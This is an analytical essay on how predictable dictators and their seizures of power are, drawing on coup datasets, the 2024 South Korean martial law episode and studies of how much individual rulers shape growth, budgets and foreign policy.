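Siaka Stevens, the leader of Sierra Leone, narrowly survived a coup attempt in March 1971. Within about a month, he had brought in troops from neighboring Guinea to protect him, adopted a constitution that made him executive president, and proposed a new paramilitary force. In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi and his fellow officers governed through a twelve-member council. After some of those officers tried to overthrow him in 1975, the council shrank to five members, and he abolished it two years later.

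Both men used a failed coup to gain power, but in different ways. Someone who heard about either attempt could reasonably have predicted a crackdown, and perhaps that it would start within weeks. They could not have predicted that Stevens would turn to foreign troops without knowing how little he trusted his own army and how close he was to Guinea's president.

*The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict can also give a dictator a temporary opening by changing what elites want and what they can do. If so, observers may improve their forecasts by watching for such shocks, but part of the problem would then be predicting the shocks themselves.

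### Firing people or moving them

Rulers can also keep subordinates from joining forces by moving them to other posts instead of dismissing them. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, a leader dismissed about one in seven top officials and moved about the same share to other posts. So if we know only that an official is about to lose a post, dismissal and reassignment are about equally likely.

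Baturo and Olar find that leaders who dismiss more officials are more likely to lose office, while those who reshuffle more are less likely to. They argue that frequent dismissals convince the remaining officials that they will be next, which gives them a reason to move against the leader first. In July 2023, for example, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later. Reshuffled officials lose their local networks but can expect to keep a place in the regime.

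We should treat the effect on survival with some caution, because leaders who feel secure may be more willing to keep officials. Baturo and Olar control for failed coups, other threats and several measures of a leader's strength, but they acknowledge that their data can't prove cause and effect. They also lack full data on deaths and retirements, so they assume that most officials who disappear from a cabinet were fired.

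All rulers want to stay in power, but even if reshuffling officials is safer than firing them, not all rulers do it. Some regularly fire officials, while others keep moving them to new posts even when facing serious threats. Between 1994 and 2020, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the state security service. Only one of them retired, and the others became ministers, ambassadors, security officials or heads of state companies. When huge protests threatened Lukashenko in 2020, he gave other jobs to the officials who had failed to prevent the protests, rather than purging them. Observers had good reason to expect this from his 26 years of appointments, though they might have expected a purge if they had known only that he wanted to stay in power.

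## Can coups and self-coups be foreseen?

An observer who can guess a ruler's next appointments may still not know when someone will try to seize power or whether the attempt will work. Coup plotters hide their plans until they act, and the result can depend on what a few officers decide within hours. A leader who attempts a self-coup also benefits from secrecy, but starts with the advantages of office.

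### Why the outcome of a coup is so uncertain

John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright built the Colpus dataset, which covers coup attempts since 1946. About half of those attempts failed, and Powell and Thyne also found that about half failed in their count.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had lived through several coups, some on the rebels' side and some on the government's. According to a review of his book *Seizing Power* in War on the Rocks, most said they had joined the side that looked more likely to win because they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

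Singh also examined coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. He rejects the ideas that coups are battles, which the stronger force wins, or elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

Suppose ten commanders have troops near the capital, and one of them starts a coup. The second will join once one commander has moved, the third once two have moved, and so on, so all ten join and the government falls. If the second commander were slightly more cautious and waited for two others to move, he and the third commander would stay in their barracks and the coup would collapse, even though the other nine commanders are the same as before. A false radio report that two commanders had already joined would then be enough to bring in the rest.

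An outsider who knew every commander's weapons and politics could still be wrong about how a coup would turn out, because they would also need to know what each commander expects the others to do. The commanders themselves may not know what to expect from each other until the coup begins.

Discontent in the army is an unreliable sign that a coup is coming. In a formal model by Little (2017), officers want to join a coup only if others will, and they learn from earlier attempts that a surviving regime is fairly strong. However unhappy they become, they may then not rebel because each expects nobody else to. But the model also allows for later attempts if officers expect others to rebel.

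The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination in one of Singh's own cases. It also questions Singh's suggestion that a long history of coups makes officers doubt new plotters, since they might not hold other people's failures against a new leader they respect. If loyalty matters more than Singh thinks, someone who knows the officers well could predict the outcome better than his theory implies.

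### Why plotters' caution makes outcomes harder to predict

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, offers a different reason why the success rate is close to one-half. Plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their chances justify the risk. Like the allies in the example of Svolik's model, they need some minimum chance of success. If they gain *G* by winning and lose *L* by failing, that minimum is

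L/(G + L)

Plotters who want to win exactly as much as they fear losing will wait until their chance reaches one-half.

If the government becomes better at protecting itself, plotters will less often reach a 50% chance of success, so they will attempt fewer coups. But the attempts they do make will still start with a chance of about 50%. Capozza says that the success rate has indeed barely changed as attempts have become much rarer.

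If this is right, the facts that help an observer predict whether a coup will happen may not help much in predicting whether it will succeed. Plotters have already taken those facts into account, so the remaining uncertainty comes from things they couldn't foresee either. The argument depends on plotters judging their chances fairly well and on those chances rising gradually. A sudden opportunity, such as a president's unexpected trip abroad, could give them much better odds than they needed to act.

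The formula also doesn't explain why the answer should be one-half. Failed plotters may be hanged, so we might expect them to want better odds. Perhaps the people who plot coups are unusually ambitious, or they overestimate their chances.

Capozza and Singh agree that force alone doesn't decide coups. Capozza reports that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, and argues that command and closeness to the ruler matter, in addition to arms. A few officers inside the palace may therefore be more likely to succeed than a large garrison a day's drive away.

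The success rate of coups depends on whether researchers count conspiracies. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them.

These coup lists also change. In January 2025 the Cline Center added 94 events, including 66 that it found among the cases Powell and Thyne had discarded. In February 2026 it added another 67, mostly after checking its list against Colpus. It had earlier reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy, which would have turned a correct forecast of a coup attempt there into an incorrect one.

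### What counts as a self-coup

Researchers disagree even more about self-coups. Goldsmith used eight earlier datasets and original research to compile a global list of 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, and rejected another 90 candidates that didn't fully meet the criteria. The earlier datasets conflicted on basic facts, including where and when self-coups had happened.

Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2022) includes slower and partly legal moves, and counts 495 takeover events by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) counts only leaders who tried to stay beyond their original term by extra-constitutional means. It keeps 50 of the 279 cases in *Incumbent takeovers* and adds 33 others, for a total of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023. An earlier draft of Zhu's paper, *Power Acquisition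 and Leadership Survival*, counted 106.

The definition of a self-coup can also change its date. Most people would say President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried out his self-coup in 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution. Zhu dates it to 1993, when a new constitution allowed Fujimori to run again. Someone who had predicted a self-coup in Peru in 1992 would be a year early under Zhu's definition.

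### Why self-coups usually succeed

On either a broad or a narrow definition, sitting leaders succeed more often than coup plotters. In Asia Times, Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 have succeeded, though their data include only 46 such cases. In Zhu's data, 64 of the 83 attempts to extend a term (77%) succeeded.

The outcome of a coup is easier to predict when the person seizing power already holds much of it. If we know only that an elected leader has attempted a self-coup, an 80% success rate leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and Zhu's 77% leaves about 0.78, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary coup. Zhu points out that incumbents have the state's resources and considerable influence over courts, legislatures and security services. They can also proceed gradually and make their moves look legal.

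The true gap between the two groups may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because some failed attempts may go unrecorded. A president who quietly asks party leaders about a third term and gives up when they say no may never appear in any dataset, while a general who sends tanks to the palace and fails almost certainly will.

Zhu's data also show which methods leaders use to stay in office:

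| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow re-election where the rules barred it | 37 | 26 |
| Remove term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Become leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delay elections | 5 | 5 |
| Make a one-time exception | 5 | 4 |
| Lengthen the term | 5 | 4 |
| Move power to a new office | 4 | 2 |
| Refuse to accept election results | 3 | 0 |
| Install a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Cancel elections | 3 | 3 |
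| Rig elections | 1 | 0 |

Leaders usually try to change the rules on how long they may serve instead of openly ignoring them. Changes to re-election rules, term limits and term lengths, together with declarations of rule for life, make up 59 of the 83 attempts, or 71%. The constitution is therefore the first place to look when a president wants to stay. The exact method is harder to predict, with about 2.73 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 3.46, or 79%.

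The method also seems to help predict the outcome. Knowing it reduces the uncertainty about success from about 0.78 bits to 0.53. But most of the groups contain very few cases, so the perfect success rates may not hold as more are added. Zhu describes Sukarno's attempt to become president for life of Indonesia as a failure, although the table shows no failures for that method.

Some of the boldest methods, such as canceling elections, succeeded every time. Zhu suggests this is because only leaders who already dominate the courts, the legislature and the army can attempt them. A weaker president who copied them might fail.

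Chin and Wright find a different mix of methods because they exclude changes that follow legal procedures. For example, they didn't count it as a self-coup when Bolivia's courts approved another term for President Evo Morales in 2017. In their data on elected leaders, more than half of attempts target the courts or the legislature, and about 40% try to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. Only a quarter involve an emergency declaration, and relatively few involve term limits. Term limits dominate the other list but not this one mostly because the researchers chose to study different things.

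### Whether it matters how a leader took power

Zhu expected leaders who extended their terms to start from a stronger position than leaders installed by coups, and so to last longer. The averages seem to confirm this. Excluding leaders who lasted less than six months, those who extended their terms stayed another 9.4 years on average, while those installed by coups stayed 6.6.

The difference largely disappears once Zhu accounts for regime type, the economy and political violence. Leaders who extended their terms then face 1.22 times the risk of being forced out faced by leaders who came to power by regular means, and those installed by coups face 1.26 times that risk. Neither difference is statistically significant. Regime type matters far more, with leaders of military regimes facing about 3.2 times the risk of those in dominant-party regimes.

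The route to power may still matter. Coups often create military regimes, so an analysis that holds the type of regime constant may hide part of a coup's effect. Only 20 of the leaders who had extended their terms were forced out, which makes it easy to miss a real difference. But a forecaster predicting how long a new strongman will last should probably ask what kind of regime he leads before asking how he came to power.

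### Why a good model still gives false alarms

Some conditions make seizures of power more likely. Zhu finds that the odds of an attempt to extend a term are about three times as high in personalist autocracies as in dominant-party regimes, and nearly five times as high in presidential democracies. The odds fall by about 9% with each additional point on Polity, a 21-point scale of democracy, so a country eight points higher has about half the odds. How long a leader has been in office doesn't significantly predict an attempt.

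In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, students at the London School of Economics examine 150 countries over four decades and report that rapid political and economic changes predict ordinary coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. This suggests that a country that is getting worse quickly may deserve more attention than one that has been poor and unstable for decades.

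Even strong risk factors produce many false alarms, because seizures of power are rare. Suppose there are 200 countries and five coup attempts a year, each in a different country. A model correctly raises an alarm for 80% of the countries that will have an attempt, and wrongly raises one for 10% of the countries that won't. Over ten years:

| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 195 | 235 |
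| No alarm | 10 | 1,755 | 1,765 |
| Total | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Only 40 of the model's 235 alarms, or 17%, come before a coup attempt, but that is well above the 2.5% rate for countries in general and the 0.6% rate for those without an alarm. This makes the model useful even though it is right only 90% of the time, compared with 97.5% for always predicting no coup.

A model with a higher alarm threshold could raise fewer false alarms but would miss more coups. If it detected 40% of attempts and wrongly flagged only 1% of quiet countries, about half of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 30 of the 50 attempts. Which model is better depends on what the alarms are for. An embassy that only has to review its evacuation plan can tolerate far more false alarms than a government that would suspend aid.

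Predicting the month is much harder than predicting the year. In one year, the same 200 countries have five attempts across 2,400 country-months. If the first model kept the same detection and error rates for monthly predictions, it would give about four correct alarms and 240 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

Term limits may make the timing of some self-coups easier to predict, because a president who wants to stay has to act before the term ends. Zhu expects attempts to become more likely as that date approaches, but leaves the question to future research. Coup plotters and presidents who want to get rid of a hostile parliament have no such deadline.

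### South Korea's martial law declaration

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, claiming a threat from "anti-state forces". Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that it was the country's first martial law in 45 years. Soldiers and police blockaded the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Within hours, lawmakers got through the blockade and voted to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it.

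Some of the conditions for Yoon's declaration of martial law were visible beforehand. An analysis by GIGA, a German research institute, describes a polarized country in which the conservative president and the liberal opposition were deadlocked. Yoon also had loyalists in crucial military and security posts. But many presidents with hostile legislatures and loyal generals never declare martial law.

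A forecaster could have started from the base rate. About a third of the 46 self-coups by elected leaders that Chin and Wright count happened in the previous ten years, or roughly one and a half a year. Assuming there were about 100 democracies, the chance for any one of them was about 1.5% a year. Even if the stalemate and Yoon's appointments had tripled the risk in South Korea, it would have been 4.5% for the year and less than 0.4% for December. A forecaster could reasonably have worried about a self-coup, but not predicted one that month.

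The best warning sign was secret. Prosecutors said that Yoon had ordered drones into Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Anyone who had known their purpose could have forecast both the method and the rough date much better.

Even people close to Yoon had little notice. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the announcement. Several of them, including the prime minister, later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. A court found that he had called nine others too late or not at all.

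After Yoon's announcement, an observer relying on past self-coups would have expected him to succeed. If the observer had given him an 80% chance, his failure would have produced a surprise of 2.3 bits, compared with 0.3 bits for success. South Korea's own history supported the same expectation, because Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 had both carried out successful self-coups. But the country had since had decades of democracy, and Chin and Wright note that long-established democracies rarely experience self-coups.

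Yoon seems to have acted without first getting the support of his own party's leaders, which should have lowered the estimate. Chin and Wright call acting without that support very unusual, and in their data, most failed self-coups collapse because military and party elites desert the leader. All 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted against martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. Crowds gathered outside, and the soldiers were reluctant to attack them, according to an article on ArcaMax.

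Singh's theory helps explain why the vote mattered so much even though it gave the lawmakers no soldiers. The vote showed every officer and official at once that Yoon was losing support, and that others could see it too. An officer who might have obeyed if he expected Yoon to win now had a good reason to hold back.

GIGA argues that Yoon's attempt might have succeeded if it had been less amateurish, partly because core military leaders were loyal to him. If so, the outcome depended on how well he had prepared and how quickly lawmakers reached the National Assembly. Before that night, outsiders had little way of judging his preparation, and nobody could have known how quickly lawmakers would get there.

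Yoon's fall was easier to foresee. Before his impeachment, Chin and Wright predicted that he wouldn't last long in office, because only one leader in their data, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, had stayed in power for more than a year after a failed self-coup. Even Balaguer had to agree to early elections in which he wouldn't be a candidate. The National Assembly impeached Yoon in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

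The criminal cases have taken longer. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' rights, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. On December 4, an appeals court reduced his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Yoon has appealed the life sentence, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The Seoul High Court plans to rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

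## What rulers do once little can stop them

Yoon's martial law lasted only hours, so nobody learned how he would have governed under it. Rulers who escape removal make policy, sometimes for decades. If unchecked power makes behavior harder to predict, policy should depend more on who the ruler is when little can stop them than when others can.

One way to test this is to see what changes when one leader replaces another. Ordinary handovers are a poor test because the economy often causes them. Voters punish presidents for recessions, and coups are less common when growth is high. A change in growth under a new leader may therefore have little to do with that leader.

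### What changes when a ruler dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since such deaths are about as likely in good times as in bad. Their data cover 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and include 1,108 leaders, 105 of whom died in office. They left out 28 who were assassinated, since assassins may be reacting to events in the country. They also left out 15 deaths that lacked enough growth data and 5 that came too soon after another leader's death, which left 57.

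For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death. Growth also rises and falls when nobody dies, so they checked whether these changes were larger than changes in the same countries at other times. The changes around deaths were larger, with a variance about 31% higher than normal. When they repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year.

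The effect came from autocracies. After an autocrat's death, the variance of the change in growth was about 62% higher than normal, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes with them. Inflation also changed more than usual after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did.

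Mozambique is one of the more dramatic cases. Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalized all private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under his rule. After he died in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved toward free markets, multiparty elections and peace with the country's insurgents. Growth then averaged 2.4% a year.

A forecaster who knew only that an autocrat had died could have expected growth to change more than usual, but could not have predicted whether it would rise or fall. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero, and neither the leader's age nor his years in office helped predict the direction. We would expect this if policy depends on the individual where constraints are weak and outsiders know little about that individual.

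Only 22 of the leaders who died led democracies, so Jones and Olken could have missed a real effect there. They also found no effect on average in the poorest countries, and they suggest that rulers there may lack a state strong enough to carry out their decisions. If so, a ruler whom no one can veto could still change very little.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy* objects that leaders are chosen, or choose themselves, so we can't separate their qualities from the circumstances that brought them to power. The near-random timing of the deaths addresses part of this objection, but the successors still weren't chosen at random. If elites pick a reformer because the country is ready for reform, some of the change that follows would have happened under someone else.

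### How much of the difference comes from the ruler

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure how much each leader contributed to economic growth. They adapted a method that education researchers use to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. It separates a leader's contribution from lasting features of the country and from luck in particular years. They could distinguish the contribution from zero for only 44 (7%) of 646 leaders who served at least three years.

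Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 44. The published version of the study, *Leader value added* (2025), says that leaders of nondemocratic countries are "not much more likely" to stand out. The reason appears when we split the variation in growth into its sources, here as standard deviations in percentage points:

| Source of variation in growth | Autocracies and countries in transition | Established democracies |
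|---|---|---|
| Differences between leaders | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Year-to-year swings | 4.99 | 2.62 |

Leaders differ somewhat more in autocracies, but that gap could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap in year-to-year swings. If we square these figures to get variances, differences between leaders account for about 7% of the variation in a single year's growth in autocracies and 13% in democracies.

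Good and bad years partly cancel out over a long reign. If each year's swing is independent of the last, a forecast of a leader's average growth over ten years would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points in an autocracy and 1.4 in a democracy. Growth is therefore harder to forecast in autocracies, but mostly because their economies swing more from year to year.

The ruler may still have caused some of those swings. Easterly and Pennings assume that a leader has the same effect on growth in every year of his rule. If a dictator nationalized farms one year and sold them back three years later, their method would count most of the resulting bust and boom as luck. It would treat a fall in the price of the country's main export the same way, so they can't tell how much of the swing comes from each. They also cite research by Luis Martínez, who compared official growth figures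 with countries' brightness at night and found that autocracies overstate their growth.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test. They kept each leader's years in office together but shuffled the order in which a country's leaders served, then checked how well the leaders' identities explained growth. If leaders don't matter, the real order should fit no better than a shuffled one. Leaders' identities seemed to explain 27.5% of the variation in growth in the real data and 24.4% in the shuffled data, so chance alone can produce most of the apparent effect. But only 3 of 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the real order.

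Berry and Fowler then divided the countries into three groups. In the 35 that were always democracies, about half of the shuffles fitted as well as the real order, so there was no sign that leaders mattered. In the 29 that were always autocracies, about 5% did, and in the 89 that had switched between the two, fewer than 1% did. These results support Jones and Olken's contrast between autocracies and democracies more than they support Easterly and Pennings's doubts about it.

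Berry and Fowler's estimate implies that leaders account for about 8% of the variance in autocracies' growth, close to the 7% we get from Easterly and Pennings. Berry and Fowler's own figure is about 23%, but it comes from comparing standard deviations rather than variances.

Berry and Fowler also point out a weakness in Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths. Losing a leader suddenly may disrupt the economy, so growth could change even if every leader were equally able. Jones and Olken still found an effect among autocrats when they left out the first two years after each death, so disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Berry and Fowler's method is much less sensitive to it.

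Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may show no effect because they choose leaders who are more alike, so the result doesn't prove that democratic leaders are constrained. If that is the reason, a very unusual president could still change a great deal.

### Budgets and foreign policy

Budgets are a more direct record of what governments decide than growth is, because growth depends on weather, world prices and much else that no ruler controls. In *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) compared how spending changed in freer and less free periods in Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Malta.

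There are two opposite predictions about how autocrats change spending. An autocrat doesn't have to bargain with a legislature, so he might adjust spending gradually as needs change, while a deadlocked democracy puts off decisions and then has to catch up all at once. Or the autocrat might act late, because without a free press or competitive elections he may not hear about a problem, or may feel able to ignore it, until it threatens his rule.

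Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly change in each spending category, relative to the change in the whole budget. They measured the L-kurtosis of these changes, which is high when most are tiny and a few are very large. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
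| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (colonial self-government) |

In all four countries, budgets changed more abruptly in the less free period. In Malta the figure fell again, to 0.483, from 2001 to 2011, after independence. A forecaster who always predicts that spending will stay about the same will usually be right in either kind of regime. But when people are less free, the rare exceptions are more extreme compared with a typical year.

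These differences are modest, and smaller than some of those between countries. Turkey's budgets changed more abruptly in its free years than Russia's did in its least free years. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes*, which covers 73 years of Hungarian politics, also finds that policy under autocracy was mostly stable with occasional large jumps, much as in developed democracies. The measures of freedom only roughly indicate how many people can block a ruler. For example, the British governor of Malta answered to London.

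The results fit the view that fewer constraints make policy harder to predict. But Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the abrupt changes to poor information, not to autocrats' freedom to follow their whims. Poor information could cause the same abruptness under a perfectly consistent ruler.

An observer can often learn something about a country's foreign policy from who supports its new leader. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) study how countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly and argue that a country's votes are most likely to shift when its new leader relies on different social groups than the last one did. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) conclude that democracies have more consistent foreign policies because the ways they choose leaders and make decisions limit both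 the incentive and the opportunity for change.

A change of ruler in a dictatorship is more likely to change the country's foreign policy, but someone who knows which groups brought the new ruler to power may be able to predict the new policy. Foreign governments and companies often know less. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expects countries to order fewer weapons from their previous suppliers after a change of leader, partly because new leaders make diplomatic relations more uncertain.

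### Firms with powerful chief executives

Companies offer a test outside politics, because some boards leave far more to the chief executive than others. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, 2005) studied large American firms in the 1990s. It counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the firm, also held the titles of chair and president, or were the only insider on the board. Firms with powerful chief executives had more variable stock returns and were among both the best and the worst performers.

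Their reasoning resembles Tsebelis's argument about vetoes. When several executives have to agree, they usually settle on something moderate, so the firm avoids both the worst ideas and the boldest ones. When one person decides, the firm acts on more of that person's judgments, good and bad.

Another possible explanation is that founders often run younger firms in fast-changing industries, whose returns would vary a lot under anyone. Adams and her co-authors tried to allow for this, but it's hard to rule out completely. Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to chief executives in general and found little evidence that these executives affect their firms' performance. The two results can both be true if only a few chief executives have enough freedom to make a difference. Even those few answer to shareholders, creditors and courts, so their power is far from unchecked.

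### What personal rulers have in common

Rulers with great personal power adopt varied policies, but some patterns hold among them, including slower economic growth. Blattman and colleagues compared democracies, personalist autocracies and autocracies in which institutions share power with the ruler, using eight sets of growth data and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. The other autocracies grew about as fast as democracies. Blattman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

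A group can have a predictable average even when its members are hard to predict. Suppose that personal rule lowers growth by one percentage point a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that each ruler's ten-year average growth varies with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the earlier calculation. A randomly chosen personalist ruler would still have faster growth than a randomly chosen autocrat of another kind about 37% of the time. Across a hundred rulers of each kind, the personalists would have lower average growth more than 99% of the time.

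The average is therefore much more useful to an investor with money in fifty dictatorships than to someone who lives in one of them.

Personalist dictators also start more military conflicts than dictators who answer to a civilian party elite, according to *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) by the political scientist Jessica Weeks. She found that the latter start conflicts about as often as democracies do. One of her explanations is that a personalist ruler has less to fear from defeat, because few people around him could punish him for it. This pattern helps an observer estimate the risk of war but not predict its date or target. Even a ruler with twice the usual risk will be at peace with his neighbors in most years.

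Personal rulers also tend to favor the places they come from. In *Regional Favoritism* (2014), Roland Hodler and Paul Raschky used satellite images of nighttime lights to measure economic activity in more than 38,000 regions of 126 countries. A region became brighter while someone born there led the country, especially where political institutions were weak and people had little education.

This pattern is one of the most useful for a forecaster, because a ruler's birthplace is usually public. It differs from the patterns that follow from instrumental convergence. Rulers everywhere need loyal generals, but each has a different home region, so the beneficiaries change when a new ruler takes over.

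Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Ivory Coast from independence until his death in 1993, boasted that the country had only a number one and that he didn't share his decisions. He made his home village, Yamoussoukro, the capital and built one of the largest churches in the world there. An observer could reasonably have predicted that the village would do well, but would have needed to know a lot about Houphouët-Boigny to predict the church.

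### Bad news and false reports

An observer who knows exactly what a ruler wants can still be surprised if the ruler has false beliefs. Subordinates who depend on him for their jobs, and perhaps their lives, have good reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

During China's Great Leap Forward in 1958, Mao demanded enormous increases in farm output, and local officials competed to report them. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1959 Mao removed the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, after he criticized the policy, which gave other officials even more reason to keep quiet.

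A foreign expert with accurate harvest figures might have predicted that the government would take less grain, but Mao wasn't acting on those figures.

Suppose a ruler will invade a neighbor if and only if he thinks its army is weak, and an observer knows that it is strong. If the ruler's advisers tell him the truth 95% of the time, the chance of an invasion is 5% and the observer's uncertainty is about 0.29 bits. If they tell him the army is weak half the time, the uncertainty rises to one bit. If they always tell him it is weak, the invasion is certain and the uncertainty falls to zero, provided the observer knows what they are telling him. Flattery therefore makes a ruler hardest to predict when only some advisers flatter him, or when outsiders don't know how common the flattery is.

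### Arbitrariness as a method of control

Some rulers may be unpredictable on purpose. In *Arbitrary States* (2021), the political scientist Rebecca Tapscott describes how Yoweri Museveni's government in Uganda controls people even though it lacks the means to watch them all. Police, soldiers, local councils and vigilantes have overlapping powers, and nobody can be sure which of them is in charge. The state may tolerate something for months and then punish it violently, or ignore a serious complaint. People who can't tell where the limits are tend to be cautious and avoid organizing.

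Suppose a government has enough police to arrest only one critic in twenty. If it announced exactly which words would lead to arrest, people would avoid those words and say everything else. If it arrests one critic in twenty at random, anyone who criticizes it takes a risk. Tax authorities do something similar when they audit some returns at random.

A person in this position can't predict whether the police will come for them, but an outside observer can predict roughly how many people the government will arrest and that it will keep the rules vague. This method works only if individual decisions are hard to foresee. Its purpose is still to stay in power, so it fits the argument that rulers act alike because others could overthrow them.

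Tapscott's explanation is hard to test because a weak state will enforce its rules unevenly even if nobody planned it, and from outside this can look the same as deliberate arbitrariness. Museveni has been president since 1986, which suggests that the confusion hasn't done him much harm but doesn't prove that he intended it.

### Whether early conduct foretells later conduct

If policy depends on the ruler, the ruler's biography may help predict it. Shi, Xi and Yao (2022) found in *Varieties of Experiences* that countries tend to be better governed when their leaders have held a wider variety of public-sector jobs, while experience in private business had no discernible effect on growth. Berry and Fowler cite work by Timothy Besley and co-authors, who found that growth falls when a less educated leader replaces a more educated one and rises when the reverse happens.

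In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) found that the leaders most likely to start conflicts were former rebels and those who had served in the military but never seen combat.

These are again averages, which can shift a forecast, but a well-educated former minister may still govern disastrously. They also describe leaders in general and don't show whether a particular ruler will behave the same way once the people who could stop him are gone.

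A ruler's economic record while in office isn't much help either. Easterly and Pennings ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true contribution to growth. Judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming all leaders were equally good. When growth was one percentage point higher under one leader than under another, the first leader's true contribution was only about 0.18 points higher on average.

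Early political conduct may reveal little about what a ruler wants, because he has reason to hide it while others can remove him. Suppose half of new rulers are moderates and half are extremists, and that all of the moderates and 90% of the extremists behave moderately while their allies can still remove them. An observer who sees a ruler behave moderately should then raise the chance that he is a moderate only from 50% to about 53% (0.50/0.95). If only 30% of extremists pretended, the same behavior would raise the chance to about 77%.

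The constraints that make a contested ruler's conduct predictable therefore also make it a poor guide to what he will do without them. Exceptions to that conduct are better evidence. In this example only extremists ever behave immoderately, so one clear lapse would show that the ruler is an extremist.

Observers can be very wrong about what a ruler will do. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, many people hoped that a young eye doctor who had trained in London would open up the country. He released hundreds of political prisoners and tolerated public debate for some months, then had leading activists arrested. In 2011 his forces fired on protesters, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people.

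Observers can also expect a ruler to be worse than he turns out to be. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and the prince swore loyalty to the principles of Franco's regime. When he became king of Spain in 1975 with most of Franco's powers, opponents expected either more dictatorship or a quick collapse. The Communist leader Santiago Carrillo called him "Juan Carlos the Brief". Within two years Spain had held free elections, and the constitution of 1978 left the king with a largely ceremonial role.

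Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen, since people remember the surprises and forget the rulers who behaved as expected. People close to a ruler may also predict his behavior better than outsiders do. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922 to 1923, Vladimir Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough. He then urged his colleagues to remove Stalin as general secretary. Lenin had worked with Stalin for years and based his judgment partly on Stalin's rudeness to other party members. His colleagues read the warning after Lenin's death and kept Stalin in his post.

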